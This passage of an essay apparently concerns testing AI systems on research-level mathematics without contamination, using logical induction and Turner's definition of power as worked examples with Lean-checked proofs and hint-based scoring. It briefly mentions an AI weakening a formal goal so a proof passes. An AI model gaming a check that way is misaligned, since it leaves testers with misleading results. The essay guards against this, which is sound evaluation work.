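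A disguise can also change how hard a question is. Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday activities in the English of around 1800. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66% to 54%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36% to 40%. They attribute the changes to the style of the language. If a model does worse on a disguised problem, it may have been recalling the answer to the original, or the new wording may be harder for it.

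A better disguise would change the mathematics so that a model that recites the published answer gets the problem wrong. But someone would first have to solve the changed problem and keep the solution private.

Unpublished results protect best against contamination, but they are scarce. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might pose and answer only a few suitable questions a year. They tried about 20 questions to find the ten for First Proof's first round. Nobody can reuse a question once it is public, and even trying one out on an AI system carries some risk. They turned off the setting that lets companies train on users' conversations, but Google still kept them for three days and OpenAI for 30.

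These costs are for lemmas, and new criteria or reframings are much rarer. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, has suggested testing whether AI systems ask the right questions about a recent discovery that they shouldn't yet know about. MIRI had such an opportunity in 2016, when it kept logical induction private for about seven months. A group with a comparable discovery today could test AI systems on it in the months before publication, if it first wrote down what had been known before the discovery.

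Testing AI systems on open problems avoids contamination entirely because there is no answer to leak. A success would also be valuable in itself. But a failure is hard to interpret, since the problem may have no solution. Open problems make better tests when people agree on what a solution must do. By that standard, a probabilistic version of Payor's lemma that two uncertain agents could use to cooperate is a reasonable candidate, while logical counterfactuals are a poor one.

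### An illustration set in January 2016

The following hypothetical test illustrates how one of the histories could be used. It requires a capable model that has never been exposed to logical induction.

The system receives what Garrabrant had at the time: the definitions of the generalised Benford test and coherence in the limit, the algorithms that achieve one or the other, and the reasons why none of them achieves both. The definitions should use his later framework, in which a program gives every sentence a probability every day, so that both goals apply to the same kind of program. The system must then find a single condition that implies both goals and that some program can meet.

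A complete answer proves two claims:

1. Every program that meets the condition passes the Benford test and is coherent in the limit.
2. At least one program meets the condition.

Both proofs are necessary. A condition that no program can meet satisfies the first claim, because it trivially implies both goals. A condition that every program meets satisfies the second claim but implies neither goal.

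For Garrabrant's condition on gamblers, the proof of the first claim turns each way of missing a goal into a betting strategy. For example, if the probability of some sentence forever swings between 0.4 and 0.6, a gambler can keep buying shares at 40 cents and selling them at 60 cents. The condition rules out such endless gains, so the probability must settle. The price-setting algorithm establishes the second claim.

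An AI system that let gamblers switch abruptly between buying and selling could prove the first claim but not the second, so the testers could see which part of its answer was missing.

Lean could check both proofs. People should write the two goals in Lean before the test and prevent the system from editing them, so that it can't weaken a goal to make the proof easier.

The system could pass without finding Garrabrant's insight by proposing the condition "passes the Benford test and is coherent in the limit", which implies both goals by definition, and then finding an algorithm that satisfies it. This would be a real achievement, since Garrabrant wanted such an algorithm in January 2016, but it wouldn't show that the system had found a more general idea.

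To detect the difference, the testers can withhold some consequences of the right answer from the system. The 2016 paper derives ten properties from its criterion, and two of them are the goals. The testers could give the system's condition a point for each of the other eight that it implies. For example, neither goal requires a reasoner to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, so a condition that simply joins the two goals would lose that point. The testers can settle these points with proofs too, though proofs for an unfamiliar condition may take some work to find. A condition that looks nothing like Garrabrant's but is just as powerful would also get full credit.

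### Scoring by the hints needed

A system might fail at first but succeed after a small hint, so the testers should prepare a series of hints, each giving away more than the last.

| Hint | Text | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| None | The question alone | Only that a single condition exists |
| 1 | Ask how a critic could show that a program's probabilities are bad | A test of the probabilities, not of the method behind them |
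| 2 | Give the critic limited computing time | Why a program could satisfy every critic |
| 3 | Keep a running score of how well each critic does | A single measure that covers both goals |
| 4 | Think of gamblers | The central idea |

After the fourth hint, the system still has to define what gamblers may do, discover that their strategies must be continuous, and write the proofs. Success at that stage would be evidence that it can write definitions and proofs, but not that it can find the reframing. Even the question alone is a hint, because it implies that one condition can cover both goals, which Garrabrant didn't know. A stricter version would ask only for the algorithm and see whether the system came up with such a condition on its own.

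Each run starts without hints and has a fixed computing budget for each stage. If the system has no verified answer when a stage's budget runs out, it gets the next hint. A success without hints scores 5, each hint used takes off one point, and a failure after all four hints scores 0. Suppose in ten runs the system succeeds once without hints, three times after two hints and four times after all four, and fails twice. Its average score is (5 + 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 + 0) / 10 = 1.8.

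The testers should publish every run as well as the average. In this example, the single success without hints is the most important result because it would show that the system can find the condition alone. Lean would identify the successful run without help from anyone who knew the answer.

The hints also need calibration, because the people who write them know the solution and can easily misjudge how much each one reveals. One check is to give the same question and hints to mathematicians who have never encountered logical induction. If most of them need the third hint, a system that needs only the first has done very well. It would also help to try the question on a current model that has been exposed to the 2016 paper. If even this model can't answer it, the question is probably unclear.

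### Scoring a definition

The same method would not work for Turner's definition of power. The testers could give a system his 2019 paper on side effects and the informal claim about instrumental convergence, then ask for a definition. A proof could show that the hallway gives more power than shutdown under the proposed formula, but not that the formula captures what people mean by power, which is what critics of Turner's definition dispute.

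Part of the scoring could still be mechanical. Before seeing any proposals, a group of experts could describe situations in which they agree about who has more power, give half of these to the system, and keep the rest for testing. Turner's formula would do well on the hallway example. It would do badly on the person facing a dozen soldiers, because it would count movements that could defeat them even though nobody could find those movements in practice. The test would be only as good as the experts' judgments, and a definition that disagreed with them might be more accurate.

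Experts could also grade the definitions directly, without knowing which ones came from an AI system. The set should include Turner's formula, Tarsney's comparison of sets of lotteries, and a few deliberately poor attempts. Experts who know Turner's work might favour whatever resembles it, so some graders should come from outside the field. The testers would first need to check that the graders broadly agree about the definitions written by people. Such agreement can't be assumed, since two of Open Philanthropy's reviewers were far apart on one paper in 2016.

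The most convincing evidence would be other researchers adopting a definition and proving things with it that its author didn't foresee. But this can take years. Tarsney's alternative appeared about six years after Turner's formula. Adoption also depends on who proposes a definition and how many people hear of it, and many people can use a definition while still doubting that it is right, as has happened with Turner's.

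To shorten the wait, the testers could give an AI prover the same computing budget for each candidate definition and see which questions it can settle. Counting theorems would favour definitions that make theorems easy to prove, so the testers should use questions that people care about and chose beforehand, such as when gathering information increases an agent's power.
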